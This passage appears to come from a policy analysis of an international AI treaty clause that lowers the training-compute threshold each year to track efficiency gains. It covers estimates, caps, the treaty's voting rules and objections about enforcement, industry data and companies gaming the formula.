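| | Low estimate (14 months) | Middle estimate (8 months) | High estimate (5 months) |
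|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain per year | 1.81 | 2.83 | 5.28 |
| Factor after the cap | 1.81 | 2.83 | 3 |
| Limit after 1 year (10^24 FLOP) | 5.52 | 3.54 | 3.33 |
| Limit after 2 years | 3.05 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Limit after 3 years | 1.68 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Limit after 3 years without the cap | 1.68 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

The cap takes effect only under the high estimate, though the middle estimate comes close. A threefold gain per year corresponds to a halving time of about 7.6 months, so a small revision to the middle estimate would reach the cap.

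The choice of estimate would affect real models within a year. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. After one year, runs of that size would need approval under every estimate except the low one. After two years, they would need it under all three.

Without the cap, the high and low estimates would give limits that differ 25-fold after three years. The cap reduces this to about 4.5-fold, but only by restricting errors that make the limit too low. If the middle estimate is true and the panel uses the high one every year, the limit after three years is 16% lower than it should be. If the panel uses the low one, the limit is 3.8 times what it should be. A panel that feared for its reputation might prefer the low estimate anyway, because companies would complain loudly about a limit that fell too fast.

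If the high estimate is true, the cap stops the limit from falling fast enough. After three years, a developer could train a model without approval that would have taken 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, more than five times the original limit. Raising the cap to five would nearly solve this. But if the middle estimate were true and the panel used the high one, the limit would end up 5.5 times too low. Drafters can't avoid choosing between these risks, and governments should make that choice when they write the clause.

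The 60-day wait costs little by comparison. On the middle estimate, efficiency improves by about 19% in that time.

The objection rule needs more work than the formula. In a treaty with 60 parties, 40 would have to object to block a change, and only a few of the 60 would be home to companies that the limit affects. The United States and China could not block a change even together. The 1987 version of the Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by counting consumption as well as governments. An AI treaty could likewise let a change fail if the objectors were home to the developers of two thirds of notable models. By the UN panel's count for 2025, that would be 72 of 107 models. Neither the United States, with 59, nor China, with 35, could block a change alone, but together they could. The United States could also block one with the support of every country except China, for a total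 of exactly 72. Governments would then argue about which models are notable, so a count of large training runs would be better if the treaty had reliable data on them.

### Objections and replies

**Compute may stop tracking risk.** Erben and colleagues report that the link between compute and ability has already weakened. Newer models gain much of their skill from extra computation when they answer questions, or from data that other models generate. The clause would also adjust too slowly for a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If a similar advance arrived in one year, the clause would divide the limit by three, leaving it 2.4 times too high even without counting ordinary progress.

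Defenders of a compute threshold can reply that it only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, which is a good reply if somebody can also examine models below the limit, as the EU's scientific panel can when it issues an alert. The clause would also need an exception like the tuna commission's rule on exceptional circumstances, so that the panel could recommend a larger cut to the threshold after a breakthrough. MIRI's separate threshold for further training addresses part of the problem, because it covers companies that improve an old model instead of training a new one, but it does not cover computation at the time of use.

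**The limit may fall until nobody can enforce it.** On the middle estimate, it reaches 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform that many operations in under 11 months at full speed. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. A year later, the limit would be low enough for the same chips to reach it in less than four months.

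Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty must also restrict research into more efficient training, because otherwise ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models. This follows if the aim is to hold AI ability constant for decades, but it is much more intrusive than limiting large training runs. A more modest treaty could set a floor at which the formula stops and governments have to decide what to do next. That would give inspectors a limit they could enforce for a few years, though it would not solve the problem.

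**The laboratories hold the data.** The panel can't estimate efficiency well if companies withhold what they know. The treaty could penalize withholding, much as the whaling algorithm lowers the catch when surveys are poor. For example, the panel could use the high estimate whenever a company refused to cooperate. Under the clause above, however, this would lower the limit by only 6% a year, because the cap is so close to the middle estimate. The penalty would need a higher cap to work.

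A treaty could put more pressure on companies by making market access depend on meeting its reporting duties. At Bridgetown, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX.

The major powers may refuse such a treaty. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In Shenzhen, he again opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China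 AI safety talks*.

The formula gives Washington another reason to refuse. Bessent has said American laboratories must keep their lead, and he thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. A limit that falls every year would make that advantage less valuable. China might like the clause better for the same reason, which would not help persuade American negotiators.

This objection is strong against a near-term binding limit, but weaker against the expert work that would have to come first. If the two governments exchange testing practices, their specialists could agree on how to count a training run's compute without either side accepting a limit. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions later.

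**Companies could game a formula.** A company that finds a more efficient method would have a new reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would lower the limit for everyone, including itself. This secrecy would hurt open research and lead the panel to underestimate efficiency gains. Companies could also split one training run into several smaller ones, or argue for performance tests on which efficiency seems to improve slowly.

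A wide definition of training makes it harder for companies to evade the rules by splitting up the work. The MIRI draft counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play as training, so a company could not exempt part of the work by calling it something else. Secrecy is harder to deal with, and probably only inspectors with access to the training code could do so reliably. Before signing, governments could at least learn how much damage cheating would do. The tuna scientists tested their formula on simulated stocks that included illegal catches. A panel could test a compute formula the same way, with simulated companies that hide their gains, but nobody appears to have published such a test.
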